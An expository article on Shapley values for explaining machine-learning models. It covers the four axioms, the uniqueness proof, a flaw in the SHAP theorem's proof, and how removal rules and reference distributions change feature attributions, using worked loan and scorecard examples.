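# The Shapley axioms for model explanations: what they guarantee and where they mislead

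## How a model's prediction is turned into a cooperative game

The Shapley value is a formula from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how the members of a group can divide what they earn together. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953, and machine-learning researchers later borrowed it to explain models. They treat a model's input features, such as an applicant's income or a patient's age, as the members of the group, and the model's prediction as the earnings. The usual argument for the formula is that it is the only one that satisfies all four of the Shapley axioms, which are conditions for a fair division.

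The axioms, however, are about how to divide a payoff, and a trained model does not come with a payoff. Someone first has to build a game from the model, which takes several decisions.

### What a feature attribution is, and who wants one

A feature attribution is a number that a method assigns to an input feature to represent its share in, or importance for, a model's behaviour. Suppose a bank's model uses income and postcode to score applicants, and gives one applicant 0.75 and a reference applicant 0.40. An attribution method might assign 0.25 of the 0.35 difference to income and 0.10 to postcode. These attributions are local because they are for a single prediction, whereas global attributions describe a model over a whole dataset.

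*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) mentions several reasons for asking it, including trust in the model, ideas for improving it and a better understanding of the process it models. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) considers credit scoring, underwriting and medical diagnosis, where regulators and end-users as well as decision-makers need explanations of individual predictions. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) links the surge of interest in explanations to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and AI Act, which both set explanation requirements for automated decisions.

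In the loan case, a refused applicant may want to know what counted against her, and an auditor may want to know whether the model uses the postcode at all. Both are likely to take a nonzero number beside "postcode" as proof that the model uses it. That inference may be wrong, depending on how the method computed the number. Reading the number causally is even riskier, because most attribution methods, as Sarpong and Commey point out, compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution. The postcode's 0.10 therefore may not match how the score would change if the applicant moved house.

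### Players, coalitions and the value function

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a value function $v$, which gives a number $v(S)$ to every coalition (set of players) $S$. In a standard illustration, the players are employees, and $v(S)$ is the profit that the employees in $S$ would make if they worked together without the others.

When the game is about a model, the players are its features. A coalition is then a set of features that the method treats as present while it removes the others, and $v(S)$ measures how the model behaves in that situation. The loan model has two features and therefore four coalitions. Their values might be these (the numbers are invented):

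| Features present | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|
| none | 0.40 |
| income | 0.60 |
| postcode | 0.45 |
| income and postcode | 0.75 |

The marginal contribution of a feature is the change in $v$ when the feature joins a coalition. Income contributes 0.20 when it joins the empty coalition and 0.30 when it joins the postcode. The postcode contributes 0.05 alone and 0.15 after income. Each feature's contribution varies because the two interact in this model. An attribution method has to reduce these different contributions to a single number per feature.

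Textbooks usually require the empty coalition to have a value of zero, but here its value is 0.40. Many papers subtract the empty coalition's value from every entry. This doesn't change any marginal contribution, so it doesn't affect anything below.

The first row of the table gives a reference score, and the last gives the score the model actually returned. The middle rows are harder to interpret because the model needs both inputs to return a score, so "the score from income alone" is meaningless until someone defines it.

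### The three choices

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that each of 26 explanation methods combines three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the measurements. The choices can be made independently. They built and compared more than 60 new methods by recombining the options.

Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, narrowed this scheme to methods that return one number per feature or group of features, which let them state it exactly. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the input under explanation and $\bar S$ for the features outside $S$. Then

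$$v(S) = \Phi\big(P_{\bar S}(f)\big)(x).$$

The removal rule $P_{\bar S}$ first turns the model into a function that no longer depends on the features in $\bar S$. The behaviour mapping $\Phi$ then measures that function at $x$. These two steps produce the game. The third choice is a set of weights that combine the values $v(S)$ into an attribution for each feature.

**The explained behaviour.** Most methods use the model's output, so $v(S)$ is a prediction, and in the loan example the attributions account for this applicant's 0.75. A method can also use the loss, which is the prediction's error against the actual outcome, with a minus sign so that useful features raise the value. If the applicant repaid, the postcode then gets credit to the extent that knowing it brought the score closer to the right answer. Averaging the loss over a dataset gives a global game about the model's accuracy.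 Another global game uses the variance of the output, which measures how much the predictions spread.

These games can rank features quite differently. Gevaert and Saeys note that a feature may change a model's output a great deal but hardly affect its performance. For example, a postcode might move scores up and down in ways unrelated to repayment.

*TopoSHAP* (Papillon and Miolane, 2026) defines two games for the same family of neural networks, which process structures such as molecules. The first helps a chemist see what drove a prediction. Its players are parts of the input (atoms, bonds, rings), and its payoff is the prediction. The second helps an engineer decide which modules of the network to keep. Its players are those modules, and its payoff is the network's accuracy on validation data.

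Gevaert and Saeys set two conditions for a removal rule. The resulting function must not depend on the removed features, and removing nothing must leave the model unchanged. Some well-known procedures fail the first condition. For example, blurring part of an image leaves traces of what was there, and Covert and colleagues conclude that it does not fully remove the features.

Three rules matter most for what follows. In them, $x_S$ is the applicant's values for the features in $S$, and $X$ is a random row of the data.

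*Baseline removal* sets the removed features to fixed reference values $b$:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S}).$$

To remove the postcode, the bank keeps the applicant's income and enters one standard postcode in place of hers.

*Marginal removal* averages the removed features over their distribution in the data and ignores the values of the features it keeps:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

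Here the bank combines the applicant's income with the postcode of every past applicant in turn, rich or poor, and averages the scores.

*Conditional removal* averages over the distribution of the removed features given the values of the features it keeps:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

Now the bank averages only over the postcodes of past applicants who earned what this applicant earns.

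Some papers call baseline removal "single-reference", marginal removal "interventional" and conditional removal "observational". Marginal removal is equivalent to repeating baseline removal with each row of the data as the reference and averaging the results. Conditional removal is the hardest to compute because the bank has to estimate the conditional distribution. It may have no past applicant with exactly this income, and with many features it almost certainly has none who matches on all the features it keeps. Olsen and Christensen devote their whole paper to this estimation problem.

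Another rule draws the removed values evenly from their whole possible range, even if some of them are rare in practice. Yet another trains a new model without the removed features. Gevaert and Saeys observe that retraining produces an explanation of the learning algorithm rather than of the particular model that the bank runs.

The method must then turn the game's four values into two attributions, one for each feature. The simplest way is to remove one feature from the full set and record the drop. With the invented numbers, this gives income 0.30 and the postcode 0.15. Adding one feature to the empty set instead gives 0.20 and 0.05. Each procedure uses only one of a feature's two marginal contributions.

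The Shapley value uses all of them. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in $v$ when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time. With two features there are two orders, so income gets the average of 0.20 and 0.30, which is 0.25, and the postcode gets the average of 0.05 and 0.15, which is 0.10. These are the attributions from the beginning of the section. They add up to 0.35, the full change from 0.40 to 0.75, whereas the changes from removing each feature on its own add up to 0.45, and those from adding each on its own add up to 0.25.

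All these rules, and many others, share one form:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} w_i(S)\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where the sum runs over the coalitions without feature $i$ and the weights $w_i(S)$ differ from rule to rule. The main rival to Shapley's weights is the Banzhaf value, which came out of the study of voting power and counts every coalition equally. The two agree for two features and part ways at three. There, a feature can join four coalitions: the empty one, two with a single member, and one with both other features. Banzhaf gives each a weight of 1/4, while Shapley gives 1/3 to the first and last and 1/6 to each of the two in the middle. In practice this may not matter much. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) reports that the Banzhaf value often ranks features much as the Shapley value does.

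Applying Shapley's weights takes a lot of computation, because the number of coalitions doubles with every added feature. Papillon and Miolane could evaluate all 2,048 coalitions of eleven network modules, but thirty features would need more than a billion. For large games, they follow common practice and average over a random sample of orders.

### From Shapley to SHAP

By 2001 Lipovetsky and Conklin were using Shapley's 1953 formula, which he did not develop for prediction, to divide the explanatory power of a linear regression among its variables. They fitted a separate regression for each subset of variables. Štrumbelj and colleagues applied the same retraining approach to individual predictions in 2009. A year later Štrumbelj and Kononenko kept a single model and replaced the removed features with random values. Covert and colleagues classify the 2010 method as drawing these values uniformly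 over the feature space, but Merrick and Taly found the original papers "somewhat unclear" about the distribution, so the removal rule evidently received little attention at the time.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, made the approach popular. They showed that six existing explanation methods all produce a sum of per-feature effects, and proved that only one method of this kind, the Shapley value, has three properties they considered desirable. The proof assumes that a rule for handling missing features has already been chosen. Lundberg and Lee chose conditional removal, then simplified it in two steps to make it computable. Conditional removal reduces to marginal removal if the features are independent, and to baseline removal with the averages as reference values if the model is also linear. The paper thus presents all three rules as successive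 approximations to one quantity. Real features are seldom independent and the models that need explaining are seldom linear, so in practice the three rules define different games. According to Covert and colleagues, SHAP's software uses marginal removal by default.

### The axioms as the reason for using Shapley values

The uniqueness proof quickly became the main argument for using Shapley values. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), which adapted SHAP to models built from decision trees, called it "strong motivation to use SHAP values". The argument has changed little since. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) restates the three properties from 2017 and the theorem that only the Shapley value has them. Papillon and Miolane make the argument most directly. They list the four axioms, write that "these axioms explain the adoption of Shapley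 values in explainable machine learning", and give this as their own reason for choosing Shapley values. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) calls the axioms "natural requirements on an attribution rule". Even *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026), which proposes an alternative to the Shapley value, starts from the same axioms, giving up two and keeping the rest.

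The first two choices get much less support. Olsen and Christensen state the four axioms and cite Shapley's proof that a single formula satisfies them. For the value function, they adopt Lundberg and Lee's convention of conditional removal, remark that it "has become standard", and set marginal removal aside. That is reasonable in a paper about computation, but it means that only custom supports the removal rule, while a theorem justifies the weights. Merrick and Taly had already complained in 2019 that papers dwelt on the axioms and offered "little justification for the game formulations used". *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) hints at why this matters. It presents the Shapley framework as the only attribution method with four named properties, then adds that one of them holds under marginal removal but fails under conditional removal.

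The axioms settle only the last of the three choices, the weights. The applicant and the auditor have questions about the model, which enters through the other two choices, the explained behaviour and the removal rule. Those are made on other grounds, so it remains open how much the axioms can guarantee about the model.

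## The four axioms and the proof that only one formula satisfies them

The Shapley axioms are conditions on a rule that takes any game and returns one number per player. Game theorists call such a rule a value, hence the name "Shapley value". Here $N$ is the set of all players, $n$ is the number of players, and $\phi_i(v)$ is the score the rule gives player $i$ in the game $v$. The axioms assume that the empty coalition is worth zero, which is the reason for the subtraction mentioned earlier.

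Gevaert and Saeys use a game with three players to show why such a rule needs conditions at all:

| Players present | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 8 |

One could score each player by the average worth of the coalitions that include that player. This gives 4.25, 5 and 6, which add up to 15.25, although the three players earn only 8 together. A less obvious problem is that a player's score can rise even when that player's contributions stay the same. Player 1 adds exactly 1 to every coalition. If player 2 becomes more productive, so that every coalition with player 2 is worth 3 more, player 1 still adds exactly 1, but player 1's score rises from 4.25 to 5.75.

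### What the axioms require

*Efficiency* requires the scores to add up to what all the players earn together:

$$\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i(v) = v(N).$$

In the example, the total must be 8. For a model's prediction, it must equal the prediction minus the reference score. Machine-learning papers also call this property completeness or local accuracy.

*Symmetry* requires equal scores for symmetric players. Players $i$ and $j$ are symmetric if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every coalition $S$ that contains neither of them. *Advances in Value Theory* (1990) also calls the axiom "equal treatment". Many authors use "symmetry" for a stronger condition, which Gevaert and Saeys call anonymity. It requires that if the players exchange labels, the scores move with the labels. Anonymity implies symmetry because exchanging the labels of two symmetric players does not change the game.

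The *null* axiom requires a score of zero for a player who never changes a coalition's worth by joining it. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every coalition $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$.

The *dummy* axiom applies to any player $i$ who adds the same amount to every coalition. That amount must be $v(\{i\})$, and the axiom requires $\phi_i(v) = v(\{i\})$. Player 1 in the example is a dummy player and must get 1. A null player is a dummy player whose amount is zero.

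*Linearity* requires that for any two games $v$ and $w$ with the same players, and any numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$,

$$\phi_i(\alpha v + \beta w) = \alpha\,\phi_i(v) + \beta\,\phi_i(w).$$

If the same employees run a shop and a workshop, and the business's total profit is the sum of the two profits, each employee's score for the whole business is their shop score plus their workshop score.

The word "dummy" causes confusion because most machine-learning papers use it for the null axiom. Sarpong and Commey, for example, label the null axiom "Dummy / Null Player". This is harmless when efficiency and linearity also hold, because the null axiom then implies the dummy axiom. The example shows why if we split it into two games. In the first, a coalition is worth 1 if it includes player 1 and 0 otherwise. Players 2 and 3 are null in this game, so efficiency gives player 1 the whole 1. The second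 game contains everything else, and player 1 is null in it and gets 0. By linearity, player 1 gets 1 + 0 = 1 in the original game.

Without efficiency, a rule can satisfy one of the two axioms and violate the other. For example, a rule that halves every Shapley value still gives null players zero, but it gives player 1 only 0.5.

### The Shapley formula in two forms

In each order of joining, credit every player with their marginal contribution at that point. The Shapley value, as before, is the average of these credits over all $n!$ orders:

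$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \big[v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi)\big],$$

where $P_i^\pi$ is the set of players who come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. The example has six orders:

| Order of joining | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
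| Average | 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

Many orders put the same set of players before $i$, so one can group them and sum over coalitions instead. The members of $S$ can arrange themselves in $|S|!$ ways before $i$, and the remaining players in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways after. This gives the subset form:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

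With the three-player weights given earlier (1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3), player 2's contributions of 2, 2, 3 and 3 again average to 2.5.

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The weights correspond to drawing a size between 0 and $n-1$, each with the same probability, and then drawing a coalition of that size, so the coalitions are not all equally likely.

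### Why no other rule satisfies all four

The proof breaks every game into unanimity games, which are so simple that the axioms allow only one way to divide their value among the players. For a nonempty set of players $R$, the unanimity game $u_R$ is worth 1 if every member of $R$ is present and 0 otherwise.

Any game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, with exactly one possible set of weights $a_R$. One finds them by working up from the smallest coalitions. The weight for a single player is what that player earns alone. The weight for a pair is what the two earn together beyond their separate earnings, and so on for larger sets. In general,

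$$v = \sum_{R} a_R\,u_R, \qquad a_R = \sum_{L \subseteq R} (-1)^{|R|-|L|}\,v(L).$$

In the example, players 2 and 3 earn 7 together but only 2 and 4 alone, so the weight for the pair is 1. The other pairs earn nothing extra, and nor do all three players beyond what the smaller sets account for. Therefore

$$v = u_{\{1\}} + 2u_{\{2\}} + 4u_{\{3\}} + u_{\{2,3\}}.$$

Now take any rule that satisfies the four axioms. The argument, which Gevaert and Saeys adapt from a 1975 proof by Dubey, has four steps:

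1. In the game $u_R$, a player outside $R$ never changes the worth of a coalition. The *null* axiom gives every such player 0.
2. Any two members of $R$ are symmetric, because a coalition that lacks both of them is still worth 0 after only one of them joins. *Symmetry* gives all members of $R$ the same score.
3. The full coalition is worth 1. *Efficiency* therefore gives each member of $R$ exactly $1/|R|$.
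4. *Linearity* extends these scores to every game:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{R \ni i} \frac{a_R}{|R|}.$$

The axioms leave at most one rule, so we only need to check that the Shapley value satisfies them. Efficiency holds because the credits add up to $v(N)$ in every order of joining, so their averages do too. A null player gets zero credit in every order. Exchanging two symmetric players in an order exchanges their credits, so their averages over all orders are equal. Linearity holds because every credit is a difference between two entries of the game. The Shapley value is therefore the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. The proof does not use the dummy axiom or anonymity, although Gevaert and Saeys state their theorem with both.

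In the last formula, each weight $a_R$ measures a joint effect of the players in $R$, and the Shapley value divides it equally among them. In the example, player 1 gets 1. Player 2 gets the 2 it earns alone, player 3 gets the 4 it earns alone, and players 2 and 3 each get half of the extra 1 they earn together. In the loan model, income and postcode together add 0.10 beyond their separate effects, and each gets half of that.

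### What each axiom rules out

In this example, the dummy axiom gives player 1 a score of 1, and efficiency leaves 7 for players 2 and 3. Symmetry can't divide the 7 directly, because player 2 earns 2 alone and player 3 earns 4. Linearity must first separate these individual earnings from the shared 1, which symmetry then splits equally.

Without linearity, a rule could give every dummy player their constant amount and split the rest equally among the others. The scores would be 1, 3.5 and 3.5. This rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom, but it ignores that player 3 earns twice as much alone as player 2 does.

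Without the null axiom, a rule could divide $v(N)$ equally among everyone. Each player would get 8/3, whatever they contributed.

**Without symmetry.** A random-order value assigns a probability $w(\pi)$ to each order of joining and takes the weighted average of the credits:

$$\phi_i^w(v) = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\big[v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi)\big].$$

The credits add up to $v(N)$ in every order, so efficiency holds for any choice of probabilities. In the example, player 2 adds 3 if player 3 has already joined and 2 otherwise. If $p$ is the probability that player 3 comes before player 2, the scores are 1, $2+p$ and $5-p$. Symmetry forces every order to have the same influence, so $p$ is one half. Asymmetric Shapley values, a later family of explanation methods, use other probabilities by choice.

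**Without efficiency.** The Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally, becomes possible:

$$\phi_i^B(v) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

In the example, the Banzhaf value gives 1, 2.5 and 4.5, the same as the Shapley value, because the only joint effect is between two players. The rules differ once three players have an effect together. In the unanimity game of all three players, each player changes the worth only by joining both of the others, which is one of the four coalitions it could join, so each gets a Banzhaf value of 1/4. These values add up to 3/4, whereas the Shapley values are 1/3 each and add up to 1.

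The Banzhaf value satisfies a different adding-up condition, called 2-efficiency. If two players merge into one, the merged player must get the sum of their previous scores. In the same unanimity game, suppose players 2 and 3 merge. The merged player has a Banzhaf value of 1/2, exactly what the two had between them. Under the Shapley value they had 2/3 before merging and have 1/2 afterwards. (This difference matters later for models in which one feature is a copy of another.)

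Gevaert and Saeys draw on a classification by Weber that connects these rules. A rule always gives a weighted average of marginal contributions if it satisfies linearity and the dummy axiom and never gives a negative score in a game where adding players never lowers the worth. Adding anonymity means the weights can depend only on the size of the coalition, as they do for Banzhaf. Adding efficiency instead leaves exactly the random-order values. The Shapley value is the only rule in both groups.

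### Young's theorem and a gap in the SHAP proof

In 1985 the game theorist Peyton Young derived the Shapley value without linearity or the null axiom. He kept efficiency and symmetry and added strong monotonicity, which requires that $\phi_i(v) \geq \phi_i(w)$ whenever player $i$ adds at least as much to every coalition in game $v$ as in game $w$.

If a player makes the same marginal contributions in two games, the inequality in this condition holds in both directions, so the player's scores must be equal. A player's score can therefore depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. In a game where every coalition is worth zero, symmetry and efficiency give every player zero. A null player in any other game makes the same contributions as it would in this one, all zero, so it also gets zero.

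The example shows how the rest of the argument goes:

- Player 1 makes the same contributions in $v$ as in $u_{\{1\}}$. The others are null there, so player 1 gets 1.
- Player 2 makes the same contributions in $v$ as in $2u_{\{2\}} + u_{\{2,3\}}$, which is worth 3 in total. In that smaller game player 1 is null. Player 3 contributes exactly as in $u_{\{2,3\}}$ and so gets 1/2. Efficiency leaves 2.5 for player 2.
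- Player 3 gets what remains of the 8, which is 4.5.

Lundberg and Lee based the uniqueness theorem for SHAP on Young's result. Their local accuracy axiom corresponds to efficiency, and their consistency axiom is strong monotonicity applied to the same feature in two models. They added missingness, which assigns zero to any feature marked as missing from the input. If no feature is missing, as in the loan example, missingness adds no constraint.

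Other papers use "missingness" for different conditions. Sarpong and Commey apply it to a feature whose value equals its reference value. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) uses it for the null axiom.

Lundberg and Lee left out symmetry because they believed it followed from consistency. van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, shows that it does not. His counterexample removes the features in a fixed order and credits each one with the resulting drop. Suppose a model has two features, and its game is worth 0 with neither, 1 with either alone and 3 with both. Removing feature 1 lowers the worth from 3 to 1, and then removing feature 2 lowers it from 1 to 0. The features score 2 and 1, although they are symmetric in the game and each has a Shapley value of 1.5.

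The rule still has all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties. The drops add up to the total, so local accuracy holds. A missing feature gets zero by definition. Each score is a single marginal contribution, so it cannot fall if all of the feature's contributions rise or stay the same, as consistency requires. The rule is a random-order value that puts all its probability on one order. Van Batenburg traces the mistake to a step in Lundberg and Lee's supplementary proof that swaps two features, a swap that is valid only if symmetry already holds.

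Restoring symmetry is not quite enough to repair the theorem, because the theorem's conditions also apply to missing features. Suppose feature 2 is missing from the input, but the game treats the two features alike, with either worth 1 alone and both worth 2 together. Missingness gives feature 2 a score of zero, and symmetry then gives feature 1 zero as well. But local accuracy requires the scores to add up to 1, because only feature 1 is present. Van Batenburg therefore restricts symmetry and consistency to the features that are present, and counts only those features in the formula's weights. With these changes, he proves that only the Shapley value satisfies local accuracy, missingness, symmetry and consistency.

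His work is a bachelor's thesis, but anyone can check the counterexample by hand. It weakens the argument for choosing the scores that SHAP is meant to compute, though it doesn't change the scores themselves, since the Shapley value satisfies symmetry. Lundberg and Lee inferred that any method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency, but removal in a fixed order violates neither. Someone who sees no reason to require symmetry can therefore accept all three of their properties and still use a different method.

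Later papers still make the original claim. Chen and colleagues claim that three other properties determine the Shapley value by themselves, and list symmetry as an additional desirable property. The fixed-order rule is a counterexample to their version too, because it gives null players zero. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* and Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey also state the theorem without symmetry.

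### A rule for all games

The uniqueness theorem is about a rule that covers every game, and the proof depends on this because linearity relates the scores in one game to those in others. With only one game, linearity would impose no constraint. For the three-player example alone, efficiency and the dummy axiom would allow any scores of the form 1, $x$ and $7-x$.

Shapley's original theorem covered superadditive games, in which two separate groups never lose by joining forces. Many games built from models are not superadditive, because a feature can lower a prediction. Dubey (1975), in *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, gave a simpler proof that covers all games. He also showed that Shapley's axioms allow more than one rule if they are only required to hold on games where every coalition is worth either 0 or 1 and adding players never turns a 1 into a 0. These games are common models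 of voting. Adding two of them usually produces a coalition worth 2, which takes the sum outside the class, so linearity rarely applies. Dubey needed a variant of one axiom to recover the Shapley value on this class.

*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that, for any given game, it is enough to apply the axioms to the sums and differences of its subgames, which are the games that result from permanently removing some players. This partly answers the objection that a bank has a single model and no interest in how a rule would treat imaginary games. In the example, subtracting the games with only player 2 and only player 3 from the game with only players 2 and 3 gives $u_{\{2,3\}}$. The bank can build every game it needs from the numbers it already has, but it still has to accept that scores for these other games should constrain the scores for its own.

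In *Shapley Value*, Hart (2008) defines the value as "an a priori evaluation of the prospects of a player". Its best-known use is to divide a joint payoff fairly. The axioms are easy to accept for that purpose, because employees could reasonably object if a colleague who added nothing took a share, or if two people who contributed equally got different pay. Gevaert and Saeys defend the dummy axiom similarly, noting that player 2 might protest if player 1 gained from player 2's extra work.

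Features have no claim to a fair share, so the axioms need a justification other than fairness when the scores describe a model. Two business partners might well agree to split equally any extra money they earned together. In the loan example, an auditor can establish from the model's outputs that income and postcode together add an extra 0.10, but the 0.05 credited to postcode comes from the symmetry axiom.

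## Why one formula still leaves many explanation methods

The uniqueness theorem gives one set of scores for each game. But a single model gives a different game for each removal rule and each behaviour being explained, and these games usually have different Shapley values. The theorem gives no basis for choosing between these sets of values, because each satisfies all four axioms in its own game.

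### One prediction, three sets of scores

Suppose a bank's scorecard gives an applicant one point for a steady job and a second point for owning a home, but the home counts only if she also has the job. Let $x_1 = 1$ stand for a job and $x_2 = 1$ for a home, with 0 for their absence. The model is then

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_1 x_2.$$

Our applicant has both, so she scores 2. Among past applicants, half have a job, half own a home and 40% have both. That leaves 10% with only a job, 10% with only a home and 40% with neither. Their average score is 0.9.

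The three removal rules produce these games and Shapley values:

| Removal rule | $v$(none) | $v$(job) | $v$(home) | $v$(both) | Job's score | Home's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (neither) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Marginal | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Conditional | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

Baseline removal compares the applicant with someone who has neither a job nor a home. Marginal removal keeps her job and draws home ownership from all past applicants, half of whom own a home, so the model's average output is 1.5. Conditional removal draws home ownership only from applicants with jobs, 80% of whom own a home, so the average is 1.8.

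The job scores three times as much as the home under baseline removal, but less than one and a half times as much under conditional removal. The home does better there because owning one is evidence of a job, and the job is what earns the points. (Taken further, this effect can give credit to a feature the model never reads.)

The totals also differ. The baseline scores add up to 2, while each of the other two sets adds up to 1.1, the amount by which the applicant exceeds the average of 0.9. Efficiency holds in all three cases because it only requires the scores to add up to the change from $v$(none) to $v$(both).

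A different baseline can produce very different attributions. If the reference applicant has a job but no home, the job gets 0 and the home gets 1, which reverses the ranking. If the reference applicant has both, every coalition has a value of 2, so both features get 0.

### How the choices multiply

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, listed nine ways researchers had applied the Shapley value to models. Two produce global attributions, and seven explain individual predictions. Those seven differ in whether they retrain the model and in how they fill in removed features, with a baseline or with draws from one of several distributions. Sundararajan and Najmi found the outputs so different that they called the uniqueness theorem "meaningless" in this setting. That is a little strong, since the theorem still holds within each game.

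Even the name of a removal rule leaves much unspecified. Marginal removal draws all the removed features from the same past applicant. Quantitative Input Influence (QII) draws each removed feature separately, so it also breaks the link between job and home when both are removed. On the scorecard, drawing them separately lowers the average score from 0.9 to 0.75 and gives the job 0.875 and the home 0.375.

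Conditional removal varies even more, because it depends on how the conditional distribution is estimated. Suppose it is estimated from the rows that match the fixed values exactly. If every value in the applicant's row is unique in the data, fixing any one of them leaves only her own row. Every coalition except the empty one is then worth her own prediction, so the first feature to join gets all the credit. Averaged over all orders of joining, every feature gets the same score, regardless of how the model uses it.

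Sundararajan and Najmi saw this happen with a linear model of diabetes progression trained on data from 442 patients. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten features' scores identical. One remedy is to count patients as matching if their values are close. They tried widths of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, but the scores changed with the width and they had no clear way to choose it. They also proved that for any baseline there is a feature distribution under which conditional removal comes arbitrarily close to baseline removal. A reader can therefore infer little about the scores from the term "conditional removal" without knowing the distribution.

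For continuous features, methods also differ in whether a feature jumps from its baseline value to its actual value or moves there gradually. Take the model $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, an input of $(5, 1)$ and a baseline of $(0, 0)$. The output rises from 0 to 216. Baseline removal switches each feature in one jump and attributes 170 to $x_1$ and 46 to $x_2$. Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, moves both features along a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up each one's effect on the way, which gives 180 and 36.

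The two methods are closely related. One can split each feature's change into many small steps and compute Shapley values with each step as a player. As the steps shrink, each feature's total approaches its Integrated Gradients score. According to Sundararajan and Najmi, infinitely many methods satisfy the four standard axioms when features are continuous. They add further axioms to single out each of these two methods, taking both the axioms and the uniqueness proofs from earlier work on cost sharing.

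### Reference distributions

Merrick and Taly traced much of the disagreement to one ingredient, the reference distribution, from which a method draws the values of removed features. They used the linearity axiom to prove that the resulting scores are an average of baseline scores, one set for each possible reference. For the scorecard, the average looks like this:

| Reference applicant | Share of past applicants | Job's score | Home's score |
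|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Job only | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| Home only | 10% | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The last row contains the marginal scores. Conditional removal does not fit this scheme because its reference distribution changes with the coalition. It draws from applicants with jobs when the job is present, and from homeowners when the home is present.

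An invented hiring model that recommends only men who are good lifters illustrates how much the distribution matters. Merrick and Taly explained the model's recommendation of one such man. Being male scored 0.03 under conditional removal, 0.05 under marginal removal, 0.075 under QII, and 0.375 when they drew replacements for the removed values evenly from all possibilities.

Similar effects appear in models trained on real data. One model, which predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, gave a surprisingly low prediction for someone highly educated. Drawing reference values evenly from the whole range put almost all the credit on capital gains, at −0.79, compared with −0.03 under marginal removal. More than 90% of the people in the data, including this person, had no capital gains. An even draw almost never produces exactly zero, so the method compared this person almost entirely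 with hypothetical people who had capital gains.

An average can also hide large scores in individual comparisons. For a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in a particular hour, temperature had an average score of 47, while the time of day had only 3 because its positive and negative scores mostly cancelled out. Yet the time of day had the largest score of all five features in more than 60% of the comparisons. Merrick and Taly therefore recommend looking at the spread of the scores before relying on the mean, or grouping references that give similar scores and averaging within each group.

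### Scores that depend on how the model is built

Baseline, marginal and conditional removal all use only the model's outputs. Two models that return the same output for every input therefore get the same scores. This property is called implementation invariance, and some widely used methods lack it.

One of these methods is path-dependent TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees that needs no reference data. A decision tree applies a sequence of tests to an input and ends at a leaf that holds the prediction. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) describes how path-dependent TreeSHAP removes features. When a test uses a feature that is present, the method follows the branch that matches the input. When a test uses a removed feature, the method follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each by the share of training data that went that way.

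The scorecard can be a tree that asks about the job first or one that asks about the home first. Both trees return the same score for every applicant. Path-dependent removal treats them as follows:

| First question | $v$(job) | $v$(home) | Job's score | Home's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Home | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

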